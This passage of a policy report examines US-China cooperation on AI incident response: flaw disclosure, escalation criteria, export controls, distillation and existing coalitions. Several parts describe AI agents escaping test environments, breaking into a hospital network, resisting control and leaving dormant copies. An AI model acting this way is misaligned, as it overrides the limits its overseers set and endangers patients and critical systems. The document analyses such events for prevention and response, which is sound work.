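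The NSA has said that it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it finds, but outsiders can't check this, and the flaws it withholds may include the most useful ones. The rules also let agreements with foreign or private partners restrict what the government discloses. If China gave Washington details of a flaw on condition of secrecy, Washington might therefore never tell the company that could fix it.

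China leaves less to case-by-case judgement. Since September 2021, companies that make software and network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese engineer who finds such a flaw in Windows may therefore report it to Microsoft but not to an American hospital that uses Windows.

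The Chinese government took early reporting so seriously that in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. The company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program inside a vast number of other products. One of its engineers had found the flaw and told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as security researchers everywhere recommend. The repair protected both Chinese and American computers.

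Two days is rarely enough to fix a complicated product, so Chinese officials may know about a flaw for weeks before users are safe. Researchers at the Atlantic Council concluded in 2023 that reports to the ministry also reach organisations connected with China's intelligence service. Officials could use the reports to protect Chinese networks, and the rule alone doesn't prove that hackers receive them. An American official deciding whether to warn a Chinese manufacturer would still have to assume that the Chinese government will know within 48 hours.

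#### Who benefits from a repair?

Both countries benefit when a flaw in software they both use is fixed. The simplest way to cooperate is to report the flaw to the software's maker, who can send the fix to everyone at once, so neither government gets the details early. Hospitals can also receive advice that protects them before a fix exists, such as disconnecting a certain service from the internet. The advice narrows down where the flaw is, but an attacker still has to find it.

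Rivals have less reason to disclose flaws in programs that only one country uses. A flaw in software used only in Chinese hospitals endangers few Americans, and an American agency could use it for spying. By disclosing it, Washington would give up a possible spying tool, and almost all the benefit would go to China. Under Grieco's formula, such an unequal gain makes cooperation less attractive. A promise to disclose every flaw is therefore unlikely. The two governments might agree to a narrower promise covering widely used medical software, though the same components often run in offices and weapons factories.

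AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret if it helps others find them sooner. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders discover only 5.7 per cent of a secret stock within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within two years is about 11 per cent. If AI raised the yearly rate to, say, 50 per cent, the chance would be 75 per cent. A government that kept a flaw secret would then be leaving its own hospitals exposed for a secret that would probably not last. Instead of disclosing the flaw, however, it might rush to use it before someone else found it.

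The number of flaws a government shares also matters. A government that suddenly passed on several hundred subtle flaws would help defenders, but it would also show its rival how good its own best model had become at finding them.

### Guarding models and responding together

Laboratories must protect their model weights from rival governments, among others, and telling a rival exactly how they do so would help it steal them. Bucknall and colleagues would therefore limit cooperation on **model security** to general standards. Countries already share encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. For AI, they could agree on requirements for the hardware that holds the weights, and on ways for a third party to confirm that a laboratory meets those requirements without seeing the weights.

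General security standards are hardly more sensitive than other protocols. The danger comes from sharing details and from jointly designing equipment, which might contain a backdoor. The United States and China could avoid both by adopting the same standard separately. They would learn little about each other's laboratories, and terrorists would find it harder to steal a model from either country.

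**Joint response** exposes the most, because specialists who help to remove an AI agent from a hospital's computers may see the hospital's network map, passwords and patient records, and could leave malicious code behind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, in which systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which need less access. These stop systems automatically, much as a stock exchange halts trading during a crash.

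Each country could install its own circuit breakers and tell the other roughly when they would operate, but not exactly, because a rival that knew the trigger could set it off on purpose. If an AI system resists control, the response should escalate in planned steps, from isolating computers to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. Gruetzemacher notes that if such a system has spread abroad, containing it requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

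Governments can settle some of this before a crisis. Chatham House suggests drafting plans first and settling enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty when states approve the plans. It also proposes that existing institutions prepare procedures they could start without a new agreement. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, already has crisis arrangements it could extend to a shock caused by AI. Such a body can bring the right officials together quickly, but it can't remove malware from a hospital's computers.

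### Which incidents justify a call?

A channel that reported every intrusion would be useless, and one that waited for proof of disaster would be too late. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, compared AI laws with emergency rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear power, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. Officials would apply them in order:

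1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it in scope, or does it belong to an excluded field such as military use?
3. Does it require immediate escalation? Examples are expert-level help with a biological weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Is it part of a pattern of incidents with a common cause?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
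6. Does containing its spread require other countries?
7. Will it cause irreversible harm beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a danger that others share?

The result is escalation to mobilise an international response, an alert to pass on information or offer support, or no action. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
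|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Anthropic's Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produce sexual images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among users of several chatbots | Escalate |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Websites linked to Russian military intelligence feed propaganda into chatbots' training data | Escalate |
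| A platform for AI agents exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed use of AI | No action |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to select military targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a school shooting | No action |

The criteria sort these ten incidents plausibly, but that is a small test, and the researchers who designed the criteria also applied them. The researchers had in mind countries that broadly want to help each other. A state was the suspected culprit in three of the five cases that called for escalation. If Washington used a safety channel to tell Beijing about hackers that Beijing may employ, it would gain little and could make Chinese officials less willing to answer the next message.

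The second criterion also needs to change for rivals. Accidents with military AI systems are the most likely to look like acts of war, so a US-China channel that excluded them would miss some of the most dangerous cases. The ricin plot shows a different gap, because two governments that fear biological terrorism would want to hear about such a plot whether or not AI was involved, perhaps through their police or health agencies.

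Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain why the third criterion doesn't require confirmed harm. A developer that notices its model has been stolen can't see what the thief does next. By the time anyone can prove the damage, it may be too late to prevent more.

### An agent in a hospital network

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that does medical research. While looking for data, the agent exploits a flaw in a widely used records program to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies files so quickly that doctors can't open patients' records.

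The hospital notices the failure within an hour, but sees only traffic from a rented server in a third country. The company has a complete record of what its agent did but isn't looking at it. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, because developers can see the early signs of most incidents but have the least incentive to report them. Governments must therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. Chinese officials could send the server's address and the time of the intrusion, which would reveal little about the hospital. American officials could then ask every major laboratory whether any of its agents had used that address.

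American officials can compel the laboratories to answer only if the law allows it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that doesn't know its agent has reached a hospital could honestly believe it has 15 days.

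Whether the incident crosses the threshold depends on whose threshold is used. Triolo thinks that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger, and this agent met that condition as soon as it entered the network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold might not be met until treatment stopped. The system that Washington proposed in September was for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An attack on one hospital might not qualify. Under the eight criteria, an agent that is still running and has evaded its developer's control calls for immediate escalation. If the company had stopped it before it did any harm, an alert would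 probably be enough.

The first message should contain only what the hospital needs to protect itself:

- the time of the intrusion and whether the agent is still active
- the addresses and accounts it has used
- the task its developer gave it
- the steps that will block it
- the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour

The message would tell the hospital to disconnect the records program from the internet, without explaining the flaw. It would also leave out the model's weights, its design and the prompts that bring out its hacking ability. The program's maker would receive the details of the flaw at the same time, so it could start on a repair for both countries. If the maker is Chinese, China's industry ministry would also learn of the flaw within two days, so American hospitals that use the program would need the advice before then.

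The message should go to technical staff, who can act on it without waiting for a minister. They would need a direct contact for hospitals in every region, because an alert that reaches Beijing in five minutes is of little use if it takes two days to reach Chengdu. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or other infrastructure as critical. Simultaneous failures at fifty hospitals might justify contacting the leaders, though a failure at one hardly would.

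Beijing will then ask whether someone ordered the attack. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely determine it at the start, and international health rules similarly apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is sensible when deciding when to send a warning, but a government that suspects an attack may retaliate while it waits for an answer, so the sender should start supplying evidence immediately.

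The United States can't prove that nobody ordered the break-in, but it can make an accident more believable. The quickest way would be to stop the agent and let the hospital confirm that the traffic has ended, although a deliberate attacker could do that too. The company could also show the task it gave the agent and any similar break-ins at American organisations during the same run.

Research on verification could make such records harder to fake. Suppose the company computes a digital fingerprint of its agents' logs every hour and deposits it with an organisation that both governments trust. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but if anyone later changes even one character, the logs will no longer match it. After an incident, the company could show investigators the relevant logs, and they could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them. They still wouldn't know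 whether the company had logged everything, or whether an official had given instructions by telephone. Inspectors could look for missing logs by comparing the records with the computing power the data centre had used, but detecting telephone instructions would require ordinary intelligence work.

Once the hospital is working again, the Americans should check whether the agent left copies of itself or stole passwords that still open other systems. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system that resists control may leave dormant copies, so reconnecting a network too early can restart the incident. The Chinese side would report what it found in the hospital, because the company's logs may not show everything the agent did there. Other laboratories would receive a short account of how the agent got out of its test environment. Within about a month, technical staff from both countries could meet to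 review how long each step took and change the threshold if the warning came too late.

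## What does rivalry block, and can the obstacles be overcome?

An official could write the first warning in the hospital case in minutes. But officials might not send it, and Beijing might not believe it, while Washington tries to keep China behind in AI and the two governments accuse each other of hacking critical infrastructure. Some of these conflicts rule out an alliance but leave room for a warning channel, while others could prevent even a warning.

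### The contest for chips

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to rented computing power. Earlier rules restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They also generally need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

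The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score, so the rule covers serious model development. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the rule does not ban such sales outright. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

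China's commerce ministry said the next day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Beijing has the means to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the suspension was due to expire later that month (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

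Supporters of the controls think a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the case more fully in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power, and feared that a dictatorship with such power might never lose it. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of that lead to solve safety problems at the most dangerous moment, which it could not do if the two countries were only a few weeks apart.

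The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worries about American dependence on Chinese models, a concern that holds even if superintelligence is impossible. In its joint report of 20 November, the committee finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compare this with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought for the same reasons and which the United States later spent billions of dollars removing.

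These are serious reasons to deny China chips, but not to withhold a warning. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994. The hotline, the naval agreement and the disclosure about nuclear locks all happened while those restrictions were in force. Being ahead in AI also doesn't protect a country from its own laboratories, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from the leading country. Aschenbrenner's safety argument works only if the leader slows down when it matters.

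The controls do more damage to ambitious forms of cooperation. Foreign data centres must now record who their customers are, which is information that inspectors checking a limit on AI training would want. But if Chinese developers respond by moving to domestic data centres with Chinese chips, outsiders will see less of what they do. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also repeals a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. The repeal changes little in practice because the government had never enforced the control, but keeping weights from terrorists is an aim that Washington might share with Beijing.

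### A trap for China, or a secret race?

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that containment and cooperation are parts of a single policy. Cui Fan holds a mild version of this view, that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. A harsher version is that safety talks are a trap, because an agreement to stop at a certain level of ability would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect.

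China has suspected before that an arms agreement was meant to hold it back. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, Beijing, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the three powers' monopoly. It was partly right, since the Kennedy administration hoped the treaty would hinder China and sounded out Moscow about ways to stop the Chinese programme. China tested its first bomb in 1964, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed a complete ban on tests in 1996. It accepted limits after it had the weapon, which suggests that it may resist any AI agreement that would keep it permanently second.

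Unlike some Chinese experts, Liu Chong is open to talk of slowing down. His proposed common vocabulary would cover when a developer should slow or stop training. He wants American companies to disclose the most, so his proposal would be unlikely to lock in an American advantage.

Americans have the opposite fear, that Beijing talks about safety while secretly racing. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The House committee's report describes the spread of open-weight models as a state-backed Chinese strategy. Evidence of that strategy doesn't prove a secret race to superintelligence, because a government that wanted to get there alone would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their best models away.

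Such fears can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. They can also be right, as the Soviet biological weapons programme proved. The Americans learned the truth from satellites in the first case and mainly from defectors in the second, not from Soviet assurances.

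Nobody can yet count AI progress in this way, so suspicion of motive is a strong obstacle to any agreement on restraint. Suspicion matters less for warnings. If Washington gives a Chinese hospital the address an AI agent is attacking from, the hospital can check its own records for that address without deciding whether Americans are sincere about AI safety.

### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, across millions of exchanges since late 2024.

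According to the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said companies everywhere use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

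Each government is partly right. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry, with official encouragement. This fits poorly with the foreign ministry's claim that China's progress comes from self-reliance. But the same article notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. Distillation also cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes the American agencies as saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered the copying.

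A narrow settlement on distillation is conceivable. When American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation in general but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though it made no firm commitment. Washington has also held back, and by mid-October had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

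The dispute still makes some safety work harder. Zhou reports that Anthropic has responded by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, because edits can help them extract a model's reasoning. Safety researchers use similar techniques to test how a model behaves in unusual situations, and a company that fears copying will be especially reluctant to give Chinese testers deeper access. Distillation can also spread a shared danger, because a model that learns another's skill at finding software flaws may not learn when to refuse. A company can still report that its agent has escaped despite these obstacles.

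### Can states that hack each other defend each other?

In August 2026, the FBI and the NSA warned about QTFY, a Chinese hacking group. According to American court documents described in ExecutiveGov's *FBI Issues Warning, Seizes Tools Owned by QTFY Hacking Group* (2026), the group sold its services to clients that reportedly included China's state security ministry and army. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms* reports that QTFY stole data from more than 300 organisations in 2024 alone and has also tried to break into American hospitals.

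Sabotage is a more serious concern than spying. A later American advisory named another Chinese company, Integrity Tech, as a supporter of attacks on critical infrastructure. Chris Butera, an American cybersecurity official, said in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in such systems to disrupt them "at a future time of their choosing".

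China denies the accusations and accuses the United States of the same. Its foreign ministry says that the NSA attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time, and prepared to disrupt it later. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, adds that Washington has never responded. Outsiders can't fully check either government's case, but both governments have the skill and the motive to do what the other alleges.

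States that spy on each other can still be allies. In 2013, German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and Germany protested but stayed in NATO. Hidden access meant for sabotage is much harder to reconcile with an alliance, because its main use is to attack a network that an ally would be promising to defend. If American specialists came to remove an AI agent from a Chinese power grid, they might find Chinese hacking tools there, or have to hide tools their own government had planted. Their hosts would also wonder what the specialists had left behind.

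On paper, the two governments have already endorsed something close to mutual help. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack one another's computer emergency teams, and they should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious activity threatens critical infrastructure. But hidden access causes no damage until someone uses it, so a government can plant it and still claim to respect the first norm.

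The norm protecting emergency teams may be the most useful of the three for AI. Attackers have less to gain from hacking a small team that handles alerts than a power grid, and both governments would benefit from being able to trust the team's messages. The norm and repairs sent through software makers would together let the United States and China defend some of the same systems without entering each other's networks, but they could not jointly defend a network that one of them was preparing to attack.

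State hacking can also make a true warning look false. QTFY's tools made its traffic appear to come from machines outside China, and sometimes from inside the victim's own network. A runaway agent that rents servers abroad would leave a similar trail. If Washington called such an attack an accident, Beijing would ask whether the agent was an American spying tool that somebody had noticed, and a denial without evidence would do almost nothing to convince it otherwise.

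### Politics at home

The people who know most about frontier models are not part of the dialogue. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were expected at Xi's state dinner in September, but attending wouldn't oblige their companies to tell either government about an escaped agent. The companies' private ownership may not reassure Beijing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They might therefore see a company's accident as a government attack.

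Trump's opposition to regulation makes this problem harder to solve. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that after the September summit, Trump said he would leave the rules for advanced AI exactly where they were and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors usually act after harm has occurred, but a warning channel needs companies to report problems within hours, often before anyone has been hurt. Trump's objection to "globalist" rules is less of an obstacle, because a warning channel between two governments needs no international regulator.

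His party lost control of both houses of Congress in November, which could both help and hurt cooperation. Members of both parties want to use the annual defence bill to tighten chip controls, and a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain exports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) also describes a bipartisan draft that would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. If the final law required prompt reports of escaped agents, a Congress tougher on China would also have given Washington reports to share through the channel.

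An alliance would be harder to approve than a hotline. A mutual defence treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas Kennedy's government set up the hotline without a Senate vote. China's leaders don't have to win competitive elections, but their officials may conceal bad news. In 2003, the government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing after officials had concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic. A laboratory manager or provincial official who fears punishment may delay reporting an escaped AI agent, just as a company that fears lawsuits might.

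Public opinion seems to leave American leaders some room to cooperate with China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey that year, 53 per cent preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Neither survey included a question on whether Washington should warn Beijing about an escaped agent, and support for cooperation in general could fade quickly after an attack.

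Chinese surveys are harder to interpret. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the population as a whole, and people can like AI products and still fear an accident. People in China may also give the answers they think are safe. When the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a method that hid individual answers, support for the Communist Party fell from over 90 per cent to between 50 and 70 per cent. Surveys of this kind are not good evidence that the Chinese public would demand or block an agreement on AI.

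### Can the talks survive trade disputes?

Governments might overcome these obstacles by keeping their safety talks separate from their disputes over trade and technology. Events in 2026 partly support this idea.

| American action | What happened next in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| April: a White House official accuses China of "industrial-scale" theft of AI secrets | May: the presidents agree to start a dialogue |
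| 8 September: the agencies accuse six companies of distillation | Later in September: the dialogue begins and the two governments announce plans for an incident channel |
| 16 November: the new chip rule | 19 November: Xi calls for coordination on AI, but no new session is publicly known by 24 November |

Three times, Washington angered Beijing shortly before a summit, and each time the two leaders still endorsed talks on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not appear in the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting. This pattern suggests that not every technology dispute automatically stops discussion of AI.

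But both governments were also limiting their disputes to protect a wider truce. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* summarises American reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. He told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The talks have survived these disputes, but neither side has yet wanted to escalate one.

Earlier disputes over Taiwan are discouraging. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on the shared problems of climate change, drugs and cross-border crime. In July 2024, it suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing uses such talks as leverage, so it is most tempted to suspend the most useful ones.

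A working channel may be easier to protect than a dialogue. A government can cancel a ministerial meeting to show anger publicly, but technical staff who exchange test messages every day attract little attention. China and the United States could make the channel more likely to survive by moving it from their trade negotiators to their cyber agencies and promising to keep it open during disputes. China could still order its staff not to answer, just as its defence minister did not answer a US call in February 2023, but it would then miss warnings about threats to its own hospitals.

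### Can a powerful state promise restraint?

The other reply is that a leading country could reassure its rival by showing restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. Restraint here means deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy, rather than developing AI more slowly. The paper mainly addresses the risk that a rival expecting American domination may start a war to prevent it, but an ally would need similar reassurance before letting American specialists into its networks.

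Making sacrifices just to look peaceful does not work well. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding a war with China is worth 50 to the United States, and that an aggressive American government would gain another 200 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government would give up as much as 50 for a gesture that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 250. The aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that the peaceful one would, so China learns nothing from seeing one.

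A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is better, because a peaceful government would not incur it. In this example it would have to exceed 200 to deter an aggressive one. Damage to a country's reputation is a penalty of this kind, but a state powerful enough to dominate the others may no longer care what they think. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They find more promise in arrangements such as escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word, although even large assets might look small beside what AI could provide. Intentions can also change, so China might believe one president and still fear the next, or fear that gaining power would change an American government's aims.

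The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that can't or won't help with it. China would then have to confirm that this was true of every powerful system it knew about and that no secret ones existed. Nobody can reliably verify either claim today, and anyone with a model's weights can easily undo much of its safety training. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the public documents that describe how developers want their models to behave, which would be simple to do but also simple to reverse.

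More hopefully, they argue that China doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose China would start a preventive war only if it put the chance of American domination above 30 per cent. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain the power to dominate, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of using that power was below 30 per cent. But if Beijing saw an 80 per cent chance that such power was possible and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, the combined chance would be 56 per cent. Washington would then only have to convince Beijing that the chance of using it was below about 54 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.56). Modest signals could matter then, especially if several reinforced one another.

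Restraint is also easier to demonstrate on a smaller scale. If a government tells a software maker about a flaw it could have used for sabotage, it permanently loses that weapon once users install the fix, and its rival can test the fix. The government could still hold other flaws in reserve, but disclosing flaws in hospital software year after year, under different leaders, would make its promise to leave hospitals alone more believable than a single declaration could.

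### What would stop even a warning?

The obstacles are much more damaging to an alliance than to a channel.

| Obstacle | Effect on an alliance | Effect on a warning channel |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for a lead in AI | Severe: help would strengthen the main competitor | Small, unless one side suspends contact in retaliation |
| Suspicion of motive | Severe: members must rely on promises they can't check | Moderate: recipients can check their own networks |
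| Distillation | Moderate: companies restrict access to their models | Small |
| State hacking | Severe: defenders would need access to networks their own government may target | Moderate: true warnings can look like cover stories |
| Companies that stay silent | Severe | Severe: governments can't pass on what they don't know |
| Legislatures and public opinion | Severe in the United States if the alliance needs a treaty | Small |

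The most serious problem for the channel is that companies stay silent, and each government can solve this at home without trusting the other. The remaining danger is that the recipient will use a warning against the sender. Beijing could use an American report of an escaped agent as evidence in its case against American AI, and a Chinese report could lead to new sanctions.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree not to cite a prompt and honest alert as grounds for sanctions or export controls. A president could not bind Congress to such an agreement, or stop a hospital from suing the company responsible.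 Either government could also abuse the agreement by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident, so the protection would have to lapse if the government that sent the alert refused to supply evidence.

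## Can states meet the threat without their main rival?

If the incident channel between Washington and Beijing never opens, every country will still need to protect its hospitals and power grids. Several groups of countries already cooperate on AI without one of the two leading powers, but the two largest were set up mainly to secure supplies and influence, and have done little about escaped AI agents or terrorists.

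### Four existing coalitions

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the group that deals most directly with dangerous AI. It links government institutes in ten places, including the United States but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the new name reflected a "re-focus" on methods of testing. Much of the network's work is still about safety. In 2025, for example, members jointly tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, they completed their first guidance on good practice in evaluation.

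Shared testing methods help one country interpret another's results, but the institutes promised rather little. In their founding mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they said they would share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". Their published work is about studying models and doesn't cover helping a member whose networks are under attack.

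The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. In April 2024, its members' cyber agencies told organisations that run AI systems to keep model weights in isolated storage and to watch for attempts to copy them. These precautions help against both terrorists and Chinese spies, so the agencies don't have to decide which they are guarding against. They can also pass each other secret warnings, which a network of testing institutes is not designed to do.

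Pax Silica is a much larger American-led group that wants to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. The United States and six partners signed its declaration on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026), and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, 2026). The declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, doesn't name China. But its signatories promise to address "state-backed overcapacity" and to keep data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the group's aim as competing with China. The declaration mentions protecting critical infrastructure from foreign governments and companies, but not from AI systems. One of the group's more concrete plans, Pax Pass, is for AI-related goods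 shipped through Panama (The National, 2026).

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that the organisation is independent of the United Nations. Asia Times (2026) repeats claims that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month, but these probably refer to the other founders rather than to 28 separate agreements.

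WAICO's members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but Xi presented the organisation mainly as an answer to developing countries that want a share of the technology and a say in its rules. In August, it was still settling its leadership and governance.

| Coalition | Members | Founding text | Stated problem | Protective work |
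|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for AI measurement | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Mission statement, 2024 | Poorly understood risks of advanced AI | Joint tests and guidance on testing |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States | Intelligence agreement, 1946 | For AI: attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them | Joint security advice, shared intelligence |
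| Pax Silica | 25 signatories, including Japan, India and the EU | Declaration, 2025 | Unreliable suppliers and unfair competition | Securing supplies, but no known work on escaped agents |
| WAICO | 37 countries, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Agreement, 2026 | Unequal access to AI and a lack of shared rules | None known by August 2026 |

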